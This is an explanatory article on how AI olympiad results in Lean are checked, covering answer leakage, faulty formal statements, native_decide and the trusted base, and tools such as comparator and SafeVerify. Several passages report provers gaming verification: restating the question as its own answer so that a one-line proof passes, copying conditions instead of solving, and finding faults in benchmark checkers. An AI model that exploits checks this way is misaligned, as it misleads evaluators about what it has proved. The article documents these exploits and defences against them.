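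Other translators avoided the trap by measuring size differently. Mathlib also has `encard`, which gives infinite sets an infinite size, and a theory of cardinals, which mathematicians use to compare the sizes of infinite sets. With either one, the size of an infinite set exceeds every limit c. Myers recommends cardinals whenever the solver has to prove that a set is finite, and gives this problem as an example. *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 6*, in Compfiles, a community catalogue of competition problems, also uses cardinals.

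Mathlib has many similar conventions. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. Problem 6 of the 2001 olympiad contains the expression b + d − a + c, which equals 1 when a = 5, b = 3, c = 2 and d = 1. But if the variables are natural numbers, Lean works from left to right, replaces 4 − 5 with 0, and gets 2. Myers reports that the miniF2F version of this problem wrongly used this kind of subtraction, and that an AI system ran into the error while trying to solve it. His rule is that solvers should never have to prove anything about junk values like these, so the translator must add any conditions needed to exclude them.

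### The answer inside the statement

The 2 at the end of the theorem is the answer, and some readers thought DeepMind had given it to AlphaProof. DeepMind's page of solutions says that people translated the problems but that "the answers within the problem statements were generated and formalized by the agent". Oktai Tatanov quoted this sentence a year later in the thread opened by Myers (2025), *IMO 2025 problem statements*.

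The Lean file can't show whether AlphaProof found the answer 2 or a person typed it in, because the file would be identical in both cases. Anyone can rerun the proof, but readers have to trust the people who ran the test about where the answer came from.

The same question came up in July 2025, when Harmonic, a start-up whose system Aristotle writes Lean proofs, published its solutions to that year's olympiad. In the thread opened by Meiburg (2025), *Harmonic*, Myers asked whether the company had included the answers in the problems it gave the system. Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, replied that a separate system had proposed the answers and passed only the final answer to the Lean prover. He had no more information to share about how that system worked.

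Markers who read English proofs have the same concern. The answer to Problem 4 in 2025 involves the number 6, and *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* says it would have been cheating for that number to appear anywhere in an AI system's prompt for the problem.

Lean users call a problem "easy mode" if the statement supplies the answer and "hard mode" if it leaves the answer blank. Myers prefers to call hard mode "standard mode", because human contestants always have to find the answer. Most test sets for Lean provers use easy mode. PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition, has a separate leaderboard for each mode, and Tatanov found in July 2025 that the hard-mode leaderboard was empty. Google's benchmark includes the answers but marks each one with a label.

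In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a supplied answer helps. They built a system from two openly available models. The first works out an answer in English, checks its own reasoning, and writes the answer into the Lean statement. The second then tries to prove the statement, up to 32 times. The table compares this system with the second model working alone on statements that already contained the answers.

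| Test set | Problems | Proved with answers supplied | Proved without |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 244 | 215 | 201 |
| PutnamBench | 660 | 43 | 36 |

Supplying the answers made only a modest difference. On PutnamBench, the first model found the right answer to 293 of the 340 problems that needed one, so the system failed mostly because it could not prove answers it had already found. AlphaProof had the same trouble with Problem 5 in 2024. The comparison may understate how much supplying an answer helps, though, because these competition problems are public and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have seen them in training, which could not happen with a new olympiad.

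A prover does much worse without a good source of guesses. When Liu and colleagues gave the second model the miniF2F problems with the blanks unfilled, it solved only 57.

### When the question is its own answer

Leaving a blank allows a system to fill it by repeating the question, as the marking of Problem 1 has already illustrated. The IMO's English version begins with the words "Determine all real numbers". In Lean, the problem takes roughly this form, with an underscore for the blank:

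```
{α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
    (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = _
```

The left side is the set that the question describes. AlphaProof filled the blank with the set of even integers:

```
{α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}
```

If it had copied the left side instead, the two sides of the equation would be identical, and the one-word proof `rfl`, which Lean accepts for any such equation, would complete the theorem. Lean's check doesn't favor the even integers over the copy, because both expressions have the right type and use a condition on α to describe the same set of real numbers.

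A program could reject exact copies, but an answer with small changes would still pass. Every integer is a multiple of 1, so the problem's condition always holds for n = 1. A system could answer "all α that satisfy the condition for every n greater than 1", which would pass the check and take only one more step to prove than an exact copy.

Myers gives the example of a made-up olympiad from 1637, the year associated with Fermat's last theorem. The problem asks for the exponents n for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The proper answer is the set containing 1 and 2, and proving it took mathematicians more than three centuries. A system that restates the question as its answer can finish the proof in one line. The two answers are easy to tell apart here because the proper one is so short. Myers expects more trouble where the proper answer is complicated.

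The trick is less useful on Problem 6, where the blank takes an integer. A system could define its answer as "the smallest c that works", but it would then have to prove that some c works, which is the first thing contestants have to show. The type of the answer therefore affects how much a translator has to worry about copying.

Provers take this shortcut in practice. When Liu and colleagues gave models statements with two gaps, one for the answer and one for the proof, the models frequently copied the problem's conditions instead of solving the problem. Lean accepted these proofs, so the researchers had to find and exclude them by hand. In their own system, they prevented this by filling in the answer before the prover saw the statement.

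Myers's conventions require a person to inspect the answer. One procedure he suggests is to put the approved answer into a clean copy of the original statement, then have a program check that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. The person has to read only the answer, which was a few words long for the 2024 problems, and Lean checks the proof.

### How often formal statements are wrong

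Experts wrote the miniF2F statements by hand and still made mistakes. Liu and colleagues had two people with Lean experience examine each problem independently, and repaired about 15 errors in miniF2F and about 20 in FIMO, a set of 149 problems from olympiad shortlists. If each error affected a different problem, about 6% of the 244 miniF2F statements they examined and about 13% of the FIMO statements were wrong.

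One of their examples is an inequality from the 1962 olympiad, where the task is to find all real numbers x that satisfy it. The miniF2F version requires only a proof that every solution lies in a certain interval. It omits the other half of the problem, which is to show that every number in the interval is a solution. The statement would still be true if the interval were too large.

The evidence about PutnamBench is less precise. In December 2025, Myers wondered in the thread *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours* (Zheng, 2025) whether the problems AI systems still couldn't solve were the ones with mistakes in them. Zheng Yuan, a developer of ByteDance's Seed Prover, replied that the team had used a language model to judge the statements and that it had flagged some in PutnamBench. Yuan didn't say how many, and added that people had done little to double-check the model's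 judgments.

Myers's suspicion becomes more plausible as provers improve. Suppose translation errors make 5 of the 100 problems in a test set impossible to prove. A system that solves 90 of the 95 sound problems will leave 10 unsolved, and half of those will be faulty. The researchers might then spend months trying to fix a weakness their system doesn't have.

This check can find statements that are false or too strong, but not ones that are too weak. A false or overly strong statement attracts attention because nobody can prove it, and a system that also tries to disprove statements may show that it is false. When a statement is too weak, systems solve it, their scores go up, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. Problem 6 would have been too weak without its finiteness clause.

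In Wieser's thread on the 2024 results, Myers warned that formal statements without solutions have "a significant chance of containing mistakes". Formalizing a known human solution exposes many of them, because the translator finds that a step doesn't fit the statement or that part of the argument is unnecessary. Myers did this for his own translation of Problem 5, the one about the snail. He posted the statement in September 2024 with a warning that he hadn't yet tested it. He finished a solution in November and found no mistakes in the statement, but this check had required an expert to write a longer proof than any other olympiad solution in Mathlib's archive or in Compfiles.

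DeepMind also wrote Lean versions of Problems 3 and 5, which AlphaProof failed to solve. Wieser said in September 2024 that the company had not released these versions and saw little point in doing so, because other people's were available. But nobody can tell from other people's versions whether AlphaProof was working on a correct statement. If an error in DeepMind's translation of Problem 5 had made it unprovable, outsiders would have seen the same result. Harmonic did release its Lean statement of Problem 6 of 2025, which its system had failed to solve. Achim posted it in the thread when Myers asked for it.

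Lean can give limited help in comparing two translations. Myers suggests that someone who has proved one version of a problem could add a proof that it implies another version. But once both versions have been proved, each implies the other, since a true statement follows from anything. The Problem 6 theorems with and without the finiteness clause are both true, so they are equivalent in this sense, even though only one matches the exam paper. A short proof of the implication is better evidence if it doesn't solve the problem along the way, but a person still has to judge whether it does.

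The alternative is to have more people read the statements. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 200 problems in advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics. Six experienced Lean users wrote the statements, and at least one other person compared each with the original problem and its proof in ordinary language. The researchers then tested 13 AI models on all 200 problems and used Lean to score the 2,600 results. Reviewing a statement takes skilled work, but it only has to be done once, however many systems attempt the problem.

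Even the English text may be uncertain. Google warns in its benchmark notes that online sources for older olympiad problems frequently contradict each other. Myers found that most pre-2006 papers on the IMO's website are retyped and sometimes paraphrased, and he collects scans of the papers contestants received.

### The dispute over shared statements in 2025

Two translators can write different but correct Lean versions of the same problem, and one may be easier for a prover to solve. For example, Problem 1 of 2025 is about lines in the plane that pass through a triangular arrangement of grid points. Myers's version represents them as lines in the plane, which in Lean involves real numbers and geometry. Another translator might describe the same lines using only whole numbers. In Myers's thread, Ralph Furman wondered whether such a version would be easier to solve.

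Kevin Buzzard had this possibility in mind when he warned before the contest that a team might privately try several wordings of a problem until one worked. The resulting proof would be valid, but the score would partly reflect the team's skill at rewording problems. Human contestants can't do this, since everyone who takes the paper in English receives the same text.

On 16 July 2025 Myers published Lean versions of that year's problems in IMOLean, the collection that accompanies his conventions. All five non-geometry problems were "determine" problems, and he left their answers blank. He also wanted developers to remove explanatory comments before giving the files to an AI system. Contestants may receive the paper in up to three languages, but never with notes explaining how terms in one version correspond to terms in another.

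Myers would have accepted Lean statements other than his own, provided that the companies all used the same ones and the statements followed conventions the Lean community had publicly agreed on beforehand. If several companies reported Lean results on different versions, he thought they would have "earned criticism for evading comparability of their results". He exempted systems that took the problems in English and used Lean only internally, but thought their developers should also test the Lean component on a neutral statement. Jason Rute knew of only one group, Numina, that had publicly said it would attempt the problems, and he doubted it would use Myers's versions.

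Harmonic wrote its own Lean statements, and readers soon noticed that the theorems in its solution files didn't match those in its separate statement files. Myers asked the company why it hadn't had the IMO provide Lean versions, and what it had done to coordinate with other developers. He had already asked ByteDance much the same questions. Achim answered that there had been no official AI competition and therefore no official Lean statements. He thought the IMO was the right body to organise them the following year, if it was interested.

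Myers agreed that it hadn't been a competition but said he wanted a scientific evaluation, for which a common version was just as useful. He also believed the IMO had been ready to supply one. The Chief Coordinator had asked him about it at the start of the olympiad, a few days before the organisers concluded that all the AI developers wanted the problems only in English. Noam Brown of OpenAI gave a consistent account in a statement that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced. He said that about two months earlier the IMO had emailed OpenAI about taking part in a Lean version of the contest, and that the company had declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language.

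Achim was therefore right that no official version existed, but the main obstacle seems to have been a lack of demand from the companies, not a lack of interest at the IMO. His answer also doesn't explain why Harmonic didn't use the version that Myers had published on 16 July. Harmonic may have wanted to start as soon as the papers were out rather than wait for someone else's translation, but Achim did not give this as a reason.

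Shared statements also have drawbacks, some of which Myers points out. If the conventions are public, developers can write practice problems in the same style and train on them. This is fairer than letting each team choose its own wording, but the results are weaker evidence of how a system would cope with a working mathematician, who won't follow any convention. A mistake in a shared statement would also affect every system, though it would affect them all equally, and many more people would have a reason to look for it.

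A more recent project, lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, covers mathematical problems in general and gives every entrant the same Lean statement of each problem. Anyone can propose a problem, and reviewers examine it before adding it to a later release. A program called comparator verifies the solutions.

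## Which proofs count as machine-checked: AlphaGeometry 2 and Harmonic

A program other than Lean checked every step of the geometry solution that earned Google DeepMind 7 of its 28 points in 2024. In 2025 Harmonic published proofs that Lean accepted, though some of them relied on a part of Lean that many of its users don't trust. In both cases Lean experts objected that the trusted base, which is all the software and axioms that must be sound for a checked proof to be correct, was too large for the proofs to count as formally verified. They didn't claim to have found a mistake in the mathematics.

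### How AlphaGeometry 2 works

Problem 4 of the 2024 olympiad concerns a triangle ABC with AB < AC < BC. Point I is the centre of the circle that touches all three sides, K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB, and the construction adds three more points, P, X and Y. The task is to prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 solved it in 19 seconds, which Google DeepMind measured from when the system received the problem in its own formal language, so the figure excludes the time people spent translating it.

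Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the first AlphaGeometry in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. They explained that they avoided Lean because it still needed a lot of groundwork before it could describe most olympiad geometry problems. Instead, they chose a small language that can express little besides geometry, in which `coll a b c` means that A, B and C lie on one line, and `cong a b c d` means that AB and CD have the same length. This language could express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) raised this to 88% in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, partly by adding equations between sums of angles, which Problem 4 needed.

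A language model and a symbolic engine take turns working on the problem. The engine starts from the given facts and applies a fixed list of geometric rules until it can deduce nothing more. It also combines facts about angles, lengths and ratios by algebra. Suppose four lengths satisfy a/b = b/c and d/c = a/d. Logarithms turn these ratios into differences, and the engine can then solve a set of linear equations to find that b = d. (A person might notice that b² and d² both equal ac.)

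When the engine cannot complete a proof, the language model suggests a new point to add to the figure, and the engine tries again. Trinh and colleagues give the example of proving that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine fails at first, so the model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. This splits the triangle into two halves with matching sides, and the engine finishes the proof.

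For Problem 4, the model suggested a point E on the line BI such that AEB is a right angle. This produces several pairs of similar triangles, which connect the midpoint L to the rest of the figure. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, a human contestant would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers instead.

### What the engine reads off a diagram

Many geometric rules hold only for certain arrangements of points. Suppose two triangles each have an angle of 30°, a side of length 10 next to it and a side of length 6 opposite it. The triangles may still differ, because the third side can be about 5.3 or about 12. If the opposite side has length 12 instead of 6, only one triangle is possible. A rule that infers congruence from these three measurements therefore needs a condition on which of the two sides is longer.

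AlphaGeometry 2 gets this information from a diagram. Before searching for a proof, it numerically finds coordinates for the points that satisfy the problem's conditions, so the engine can compare their lengths and positions. Its proofs include these comparisons as explicit statements. For example, `lessthan a b c d` means that AB is shorter than CD, `noverlap a b` means that A and B are different points, and `sameclock a b c d e f` means that the paths from A to B to C and from D to E to F both turn clockwise or both turn anticlockwise.

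The engine measures angles between whole lines, so it treats angles that differ by 180° as the same. This avoids considering many arrangements separately, but makes some equations ambiguous. In Problem 4, the engine's equation for the conclusion means that angles KIL and YPX add up to 180° if they turn in the same direction, but that they are equal if they turn in opposite directions. A reader can tell which case applies by looking at the figure.

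A measurement shows only that a condition holds in one diagram, but the theorem covers every triangle that fits the problem's description, and in some of those the points might fall in a different order. A complete proof would have to derive the condition from the problem's assumptions or handle separately the cases where it fails.

Myers made this objection in Meiburg's thread on Harmonic's results. He wrote that geometry solutions count as informal if they are in a "semi-formal" language and depend on diagrams for such information, citing AlphaGeometry's 2024 solution as an example. He had also given that solution all seven points. The two judgments are compatible, since contestants' solutions are informal too, and Trinh and colleagues describe the assumptions built into this kind of geometry software as "human-like". But the marks for Problem 4 depended more on Myers's judgment as a reader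 than the marks for AlphaProof's three Lean proofs did.

In January 2024, the first AlphaGeometry was credited with solving 25 of 30 olympiad problems. Nearly two years later, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* that one of the 25 accepted proofs was wrong, and lowered the count to 24. Their own engine also uses numerical checks, for instance to confirm that three points are not on a line.

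### Olympiad geometry in Lean

*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provided a Lean alternative by August 2026, with Lean proofs of 44 IMO geometry problems. The system first tried to translate 43 of these problems into Lean by itself. It proved 29 of the resulting statements and refuted the other 14 with counterexamples that Lean also checked. Most of the 14 lacked a condition that people take for granted when looking at a figure. Experts added the missing conditions, and the system then proved all 14.

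One of the faulty statements came from a 2007 problem about a parallelogram. The Lean version allowed all four corners to lie on a single line, with two of them at the same point, and the conclusion fails in that case. An engine that works from a drawing of a proper parallelogram would probably not have checked it.

People miss these conditions too. Shen and colleagues asked three experts to compare 200 machine-written geometry statements with the original problems, and the majority accepted 157 of them. The system then found counterexamples to 22 of the 157.

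MechGeo also uses outside software, but without adding it to the trusted base. It turns parts of a geometry problem into polynomial equations and may use a computer algebra program to help with them. Suppose x − y = 0 is known and the goal is to prove that x² − y² = 0. The algebra program supplies the factor x + y, and Lean checks that x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y). If the program returns the wrong factor, the check fails. The real equations are much longer, but Lean checks them in the same way.

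Proving everything in Lean can also change which argument a system chooses. Problem 1 of the 2025 olympiad concerns lines through a triangle of grid points, and a typical human solution uses the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a picture but awkward to prove in Lean. Harmonic's system Aristotle avoided this fact with a more algebraic proof using rearrangements in which no object keeps its original place.

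### Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 problems

*Aristotle* (Harmonic team, 2025) reports solutions to five of the six 2025 problems. For the four outside geometry, the system wrote a proof in ordinary language, divided it into small intermediate results and translated those into Lean. A search program then tried to prove each one. If the main theorem remained unproved, the system revised the results it had failed to prove and tried again.

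This process corrected at least one bad argument. An early draft for Problem 4 said that a sequence of positive integers "becomes strictly decreasing" and must therefore eventually become constant. A strictly decreasing sequence can't become constant, because its terms never repeat. The error came from confusing several meanings of "decreasing". Aristotle repaired the argument while translating it into Lean, whereas a human marker might have missed or forgiven the error.

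The Harmonic team counted a problem as solved only if Aristotle produced a Lean proof with no gaps and no unsound axioms, except that for geometry they also accepted "machine-verified" solutions from outside Lean. Their geometry engine, Yuclid, follows AlphaGeometry's approach and begins by finding every rule whose conditions and conclusion hold numerically in the diagram. Myers's objection to AlphaGeometry therefore also applies to Yuclid.

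Martin Dvořák soon pointed out another problem with the Lean proofs. The solution to Problem 3 and both of Harmonic's solutions to Problem 4 used an axiom called `Lean.ofReduceBool`, and he asked whether this mattered. The axiom came from a tactic named `native_decide`.

Lean can prove some statements by calculation. With the tactic `decide`, the kernel does the calculation itself by unfolding definitions, which is slow and doesn't work for every function. `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds the result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without repeating the calculation.

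The trusted base then includes the compiler and every place where a library makes the compiler replace a mathematical definition with faster code, since the code must always give the same result as the definition. The compiler and these replacements are much harder to examine than the kernel. Niels Voss argued that if a proof might be intended to deceive its reader, people should treat the axiom like the one behind `sorry`.

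Alex Meiburg, who works at Harmonic, went through the files and listed every use:

| Proof | Uses of `native_decide` | What the compiled code worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | 1 | The power of 2 in 8, which is 3 |
| Problem 4, first proof | 4 | Once, that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three members; three times, a result that involves sorting |
| Problem 4, second proof | 11 | Ten similar powers and one prime factorisation |

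The Problem 3 proof therefore relies on the compiler for the fact that 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. Only one of the sixteen calculations, the one about {1, 2, 3}, works with ordinary `decide`. The others use functions whose definitions the kernel can't unfold in this way. Other kinds of proof may work, and Bhavik Mehta suggested a library theorem that would probably help with some of the Problem 4 cases.

Kim Morrison, another Lean expert, read all the uses of `native_decide` the morning after the release and thought they were correct. Two were still worrying because the compiled code hit an error, substituted a default value and continued. Myers suspected the cause was Harmonic's formal statement of Problem 4, which is about the three largest proper divisors of a number. The statement picks divisors from a list by position without requiring the list to be long enough. Morrison accepted that the results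 were true but found this "not reassuring".

Mehta reported two faults in how Harmonic had packaged the proofs. Because of the mismatch between the solution files and the statement files, a reader who had checked only the statement files would not know exactly what Aristotle had proved. Lean's usual build command also didn't check any of the solutions, so someone could run it, see no errors and wrongly conclude that Lean had accepted all the proofs. Dvořák did build everything successfully on his own computer, so the second fault was in the project's configuration.

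The source of the answers also remained unclear in July. Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, attributed them to a separate system, and the mathematician Emily Riehl asked whether that system had written the full Lean statements too. Nobody from Harmonic replied to her in the thread. In October, *Aristotle* reported that people had translated all the problems into Lean by hand, and that a language model with access to simple mathematical programming tools had generated candidate answers.

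### Myers's rule and Harmonic's reply

Achim defended `native_decide` as a very powerful tactic that Harmonic was "not too eager to kill". The company rarely found cases where the tactic gave incorrect results, and when it did, it reported them to Lean's developers and changed Aristotle to avoid them. Harmonic could also switch the tactic off with little loss of performance if an application needed a smaller trusted base, but Achim did not think this was necessary for training a system to reason.

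Myers answered that if someone has to review a proof by hand, as Morrison had done, it is an informal solution. He defined a formally verified proof as a term of the right type that depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. He accepted `native_decide`, like `sorry`, in an unfinished proof, but thought the finished version shouldn't contain either.

By this rule, Harmonic had published formally verified solutions to only two problems, 1 and 5, unless it also had a Lean proof for the geometry problem. The rule may seem harsh, since it groups a proof that relies on a compiler to check that 8 = 2³ with a proof written entirely in English. Morrison checked the sixteen small calculations in a morning, which is far less work than marking five olympiad scripts. Voss suggested a softer rule, under which the original proof would count if replacing `native_decide` with `decide` was enough to remove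 the axiom, but that replacement works for only one of the sixteen calculations.

Myers's rule is easier to apply because a program can do it. Under a more lenient rule, someone has to decide which calculations are simple enough to excuse, and judge-free evaluation is supposed to avoid such decisions. Harmonic's files were also too long to read casually. Justin Asher counted about 96,000 characters in the solution to Problem 1 and 98,000 in the solution to Problem 5. The longest human-written IMO solution he found in Lean had 47,000.

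Achim's defence also partly weakens Harmonic's case, because if Aristotle performs almost as well without `native_decide`, the company could have avoided the dispute by switching it off for the olympiad. Harmonic's own bug reports show that the tactic sometimes fails, though rarely. But Achim was describing how Harmonic trains its system, and a fast tool that is almost always right may be good enough for training even if it isn't for a published proof.

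GasStationManager, the pseudonymous developer of the proof-checking tool SafeVerify, hoped developers would make `native_decide` safe enough for AI systems to use without manual review, rather than have everyone give it up. GasStationManager thought trusting the compiler might be acceptable, but only without its known flaws. Myers expected that a better tactic could follow the same calculation and produce a term for the kernel to check, except perhaps for computations whose results fill a terabyte.

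### Rechecking a finished proof

Lean's reference manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks. One of the simplest is to list the axioms a theorem depends on and confirm that it uses none beyond the three standard ones. These are `propext`, which makes two propositions equal if each implies the other; `Quot.sound`, which lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal; and `Classical.choice`, which picks an object from any collection that isn't empty. The list would also include any axiom added to prove a particular theorem. Rute (2025) warned people presenting AI-generated results that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

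In Harmonic's files, one general axiom covered all sixteen uses of the compiler, so Dvořák's discovery didn't show how many there were or what they calculated. Since version 4.29, Lean has instead created a separate axiom for each calculation it hands to the compiler, so the list of axioms names each one. This makes manual review easier, but the proof would still be informal under Myers's rule.

The list of axioms comes from the same Lean installation that built the proof. As a further test, a tool called lean4checker reads the compiled files and runs the stored proofs through the kernel again. This can catch a theorem that another part of the software added without a kernel check. The tool can't verify proofs that use `native_decide`, because it has no access to the compiler.

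Neither check shows whether the theorem is the one the system was supposed to prove. Rute (2025) proposed a tool to check this in May, two months before Harmonic's release. One party would write a trusted version of the theorem statement, an AI system or another untrusted party would supply the proof, and the tool would confirm that both files contained the same statement. Rute also wanted the tool to trace the axioms itself, because the usual command for listing them is part of Lean's user interface and may have bugs.

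SafeVerify works in much this way. It compares two compiled files, one with the original theorem and one with the submitted proof. Its entry on Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages, suggests compiling the submission in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. This precaution is sensible because Lean files can run programs while they compile.

Lean's developers built a similar tool called comparator. The problem setter writes a challenge file with `sorry` in place of each proof, and the solver returns a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, exports the proof terms and checks them outside the sandbox. A solution passes only if its statement and every definition the statement depends on match the challenge exactly, its proof uses only the axioms the setter allowed, and the kernel accepts it.

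Comparator can run several kernels on the same proof, so a bug in one isn't enough to get an invalid proof accepted. Lean now comes with five, including the official kernel, two that have been proved correct, and nanoda, which outside developers wrote in a different programming language. All of them could still share a bug, and the sandbox or comparator itself could be faulty.

These checks would have settled several complaints about Harmonic's files automatically. Comparator would have rejected any solution that didn't match the statement it was meant to prove. With only the standard axioms allowed, it would also have rejected the proofs that used `native_decide`. It could not have shown Riehl where the answers came from, and it cannot check an AlphaGeometry 2 solution, which contains no Lean term.

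### Checking practice in 2026

Developers adopted the stricter tools gradually. In December 2025, Rute encouraged people to try Comparator but called it a beta version at best (*Does anyone use Comparator?*, 2025). An earlier edition of The Lean Language Reference recommended Comparator only for high-risk cases, such as marketplaces for proofs and competitions with large rewards. By December 2026, the manual had added "unaligned AI" to the examples.

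Some benchmarks now build these checks into their format. According to Reservoir's *lean eval*, a solver receives a workspace with a fixed challenge file and fixed comparator settings, and writes the proof in separate files. Shen and colleagues also required their geometry proofs to match the original statement exactly, contain no `sorry` and use only permitted axioms. Axiom Math, a company that develops Lean provers, offers comparator as a slower and more thorough alternative to its usual check, according to its documentation page *comparator*. The version described there works only with Lean 4.21.0, so proofs written for other versions may fail for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

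Other benchmarks rely on simpler scripts. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 1,000 gaps that people had left in real Lean projects. AI provers have found faults in checking set-ups, including this study's. The researchers fixed the fault they found and recommended adding lean4checker, SafeVerify or a similar tool.

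## Seed-Prover in 2025: Lean proofs with a mark from the IMO

The Chinese technology company ByteDance took part in the 2025 olympiad by official invitation, using Seed-Prover, a system that writes its proofs in Lean. According to ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's AI research team, the IMO certified a score of 30 out of 42. Four complete solutions earned 28 points. The other two points were for an unfinished solution to Problem 1 and depended on a person's judgment, because Lean cannot award partial marks.

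### Proofs built from lemmas

AlphaProof searched for a proof one tactic at a time. Seed-Prover is a language model that writes a whole Lean proof at once, but it has to begin with lemmas, smaller results that help prove the main theorem. In *Seed-Prover*, Luoxin Chen, Jinming Gu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the theorem 1 + 2 = 3. The first lemma is 1 + 1 = 2, the second is 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, and the theorem follows from both.

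Lean can check each lemma separately, so a failed proof may still contain usable lemmas. Seed-Prover keeps the lemmas that passed and revises the proof using Lean's error messages and its own summary of the attempt. With these revisions, it proved Problem 2 of the 2022 olympiad on a budget equivalent to at most 256 complete attempts, compared with 8,192 without them.

For the hardest problems, the system first writes about 5,000 conjectures. If the problem is about an unknown function, one might be that the function never takes the same value twice. The system tries to prove or disprove every conjecture and adds those it proves to a pool of lemmas, which grows to several thousand over a few days. It then picks a few hundred for the final attempt, favouring those that were hard to prove and that a language model rates as relevant.

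Seed-Prover leaves geometry to a separate program, Seed-Geometry, which works much as AlphaGeometry 2 does. Its proofs are not in Lean either.

### Three days in July

People at ByteDance translated the problems into Lean. Seed1.6-Thinking, another of the company's models, proposed answers to the "determine" problems before the translation. The IMO required all solutions by 18 July, which gave the system about three days.

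| Problem | Subject | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics | 2 | Unfinished at the deadline, complete after four more days |
| 2 | Geometry | 7 | Solved by Seed-Geometry in 2 seconds |
| 3 | Number theory | 7 | Solved in 3 days |
| 4 | Number theory | 7 | Solved in 3 days |
| 5 | Combinatorics and algebra | 7 | Solved in 1 day |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 0 | No solution |

The Lean proof of Problem 3 is 2,000 lines long, and those of Problems 1 and 4 are about 4,000 lines each. It is unclear whether anyone at the IMO read them. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the online repository that holds the proofs, also has English versions for Problems 2 to 5, the four that earned full marks. The company thanked the IMO for help with the grading but did not say what the markers received. The English versions seem more likely, since few coordinators would want to read 4,000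 lines of code. In that case, a mistake in the English could have lost points even though the Lean proof was correct.

### What the two points were for

In Problem 1, a line is sunny if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. For a given whole number n of at least 3, n different lines must cover the triangle of grid points (a, b), where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. The problem is to find how many of those lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every such n.

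A solution has two parts. The first is a construction showing that 0, 1 and 3 sunny lines are possible. When n = 3, the vertical lines x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3 cover all six points, and none of them is sunny. The line x = 3 covers only (3, 1), so replacing it with a sunny line through that point gives one sunny line. The lines joining (1, 1) to (2, 2), (1, 2) to (3, 1), and (1, 3) to (2, 1) also cover all six points, and all three are sunny. Each time n increases by 1, it adds one diagonal row of points, which a single line parallel to x + y = 0 covers without changing the number of sunny lines.

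The second, harder part is to prove that no other number is possible. ByteDance Seed (2025) wrote in its longer announcement on the Lean forum that Seed-Prover "only found the correct construction" during the contest, so the two points were presumably for the first part. Outsiders can't confirm this, because the mark scheme is confidential and the repository lists only the later, complete proof of Problem 1, which the IMO did not score. ByteDance also hasn't said whether the construction it submitted was a Lean proof or an explanation in English.

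A Lean proof at this stage would look roughly like this, with `possible n` standing for the set of numbers that can occur:

```
theorem p1 (n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) : possible n = {0, 1, 3} := by
  apply Set.Subset.antisymm
  · sorry                    -- no other number is possible
  · exact construction n hn  -- 0, 1 and 3 are possible
```

Lean accepts this outline with a warning that it contains a `sorry`. It would give the same warning if the system had proved the hard part and left out the construction, though a marker would surely give that version more points. Lean can confirm that the construction is correct, with more certainty than a marker usually has about a student's fragment, but someone still has to decide how many points it deserves.

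Coordinators and team leaders would settle that by discussion for a student's script. They have little to discuss when a proof is complete and correct, so the two points for Problem 1 depended much more on human judgment than the other 28 did.

ByteDance faced a similar difficulty when it trained Seed-Prover's successor. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns an English proof into a Lean outline, with a `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof. Lean can check that the theorem follows from the lemmas, but an outline could pass this check with a lemma that is false or as hard as the theorem itself. The researchers therefore used language models to look for false lemmas and rate the outline as a whole, including whether it made the problem easier. An outline earned a reward only if Lean accepted it, it had at least three lemmas, and its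 rating was at least 0.7.

So when the developers wanted to reward unfinished work, they brought back a judge, this time a model. If the model approves a bad outline, it wastes computing time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted, because Lean still checks the finished proof.

A system can earn part marks without a judge if someone sets their values in advance. Google's benchmark of olympiad problems splits some of them into separate theorems to allow partial credit. Problem 1 could become one theorem for the construction and another for the rest, each worth a fixed number of points, and Lean could then do all the scoring. But a system would get no points for progress that the person writing the theorems hadn't anticipated.

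Human markers don't always add up points for separate parts either. Chen, who wrote the olympiad solution notes, explains that markers at the USA Mathematical Olympiad often decide first whether a solution has all the main ideas, then take a little off a nearly complete solution or give a little to an incomplete one. Other organisers avoid partial credit altogether. In SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a competition in abstract algebra, a Lean program accepts or rejects each answer, as the IMO Grand Challenge proposed in 2019.

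### Thirty points or 28

Under an all-or-nothing rule, Seed-Prover would score 28, the same as Google DeepMind in 2024, which also had three Lean proofs and one geometry proof from outside Lean. A score of 28 was one point short of gold in 2024 and seven points short in 2025, when 67 contestants reached the gold threshold.

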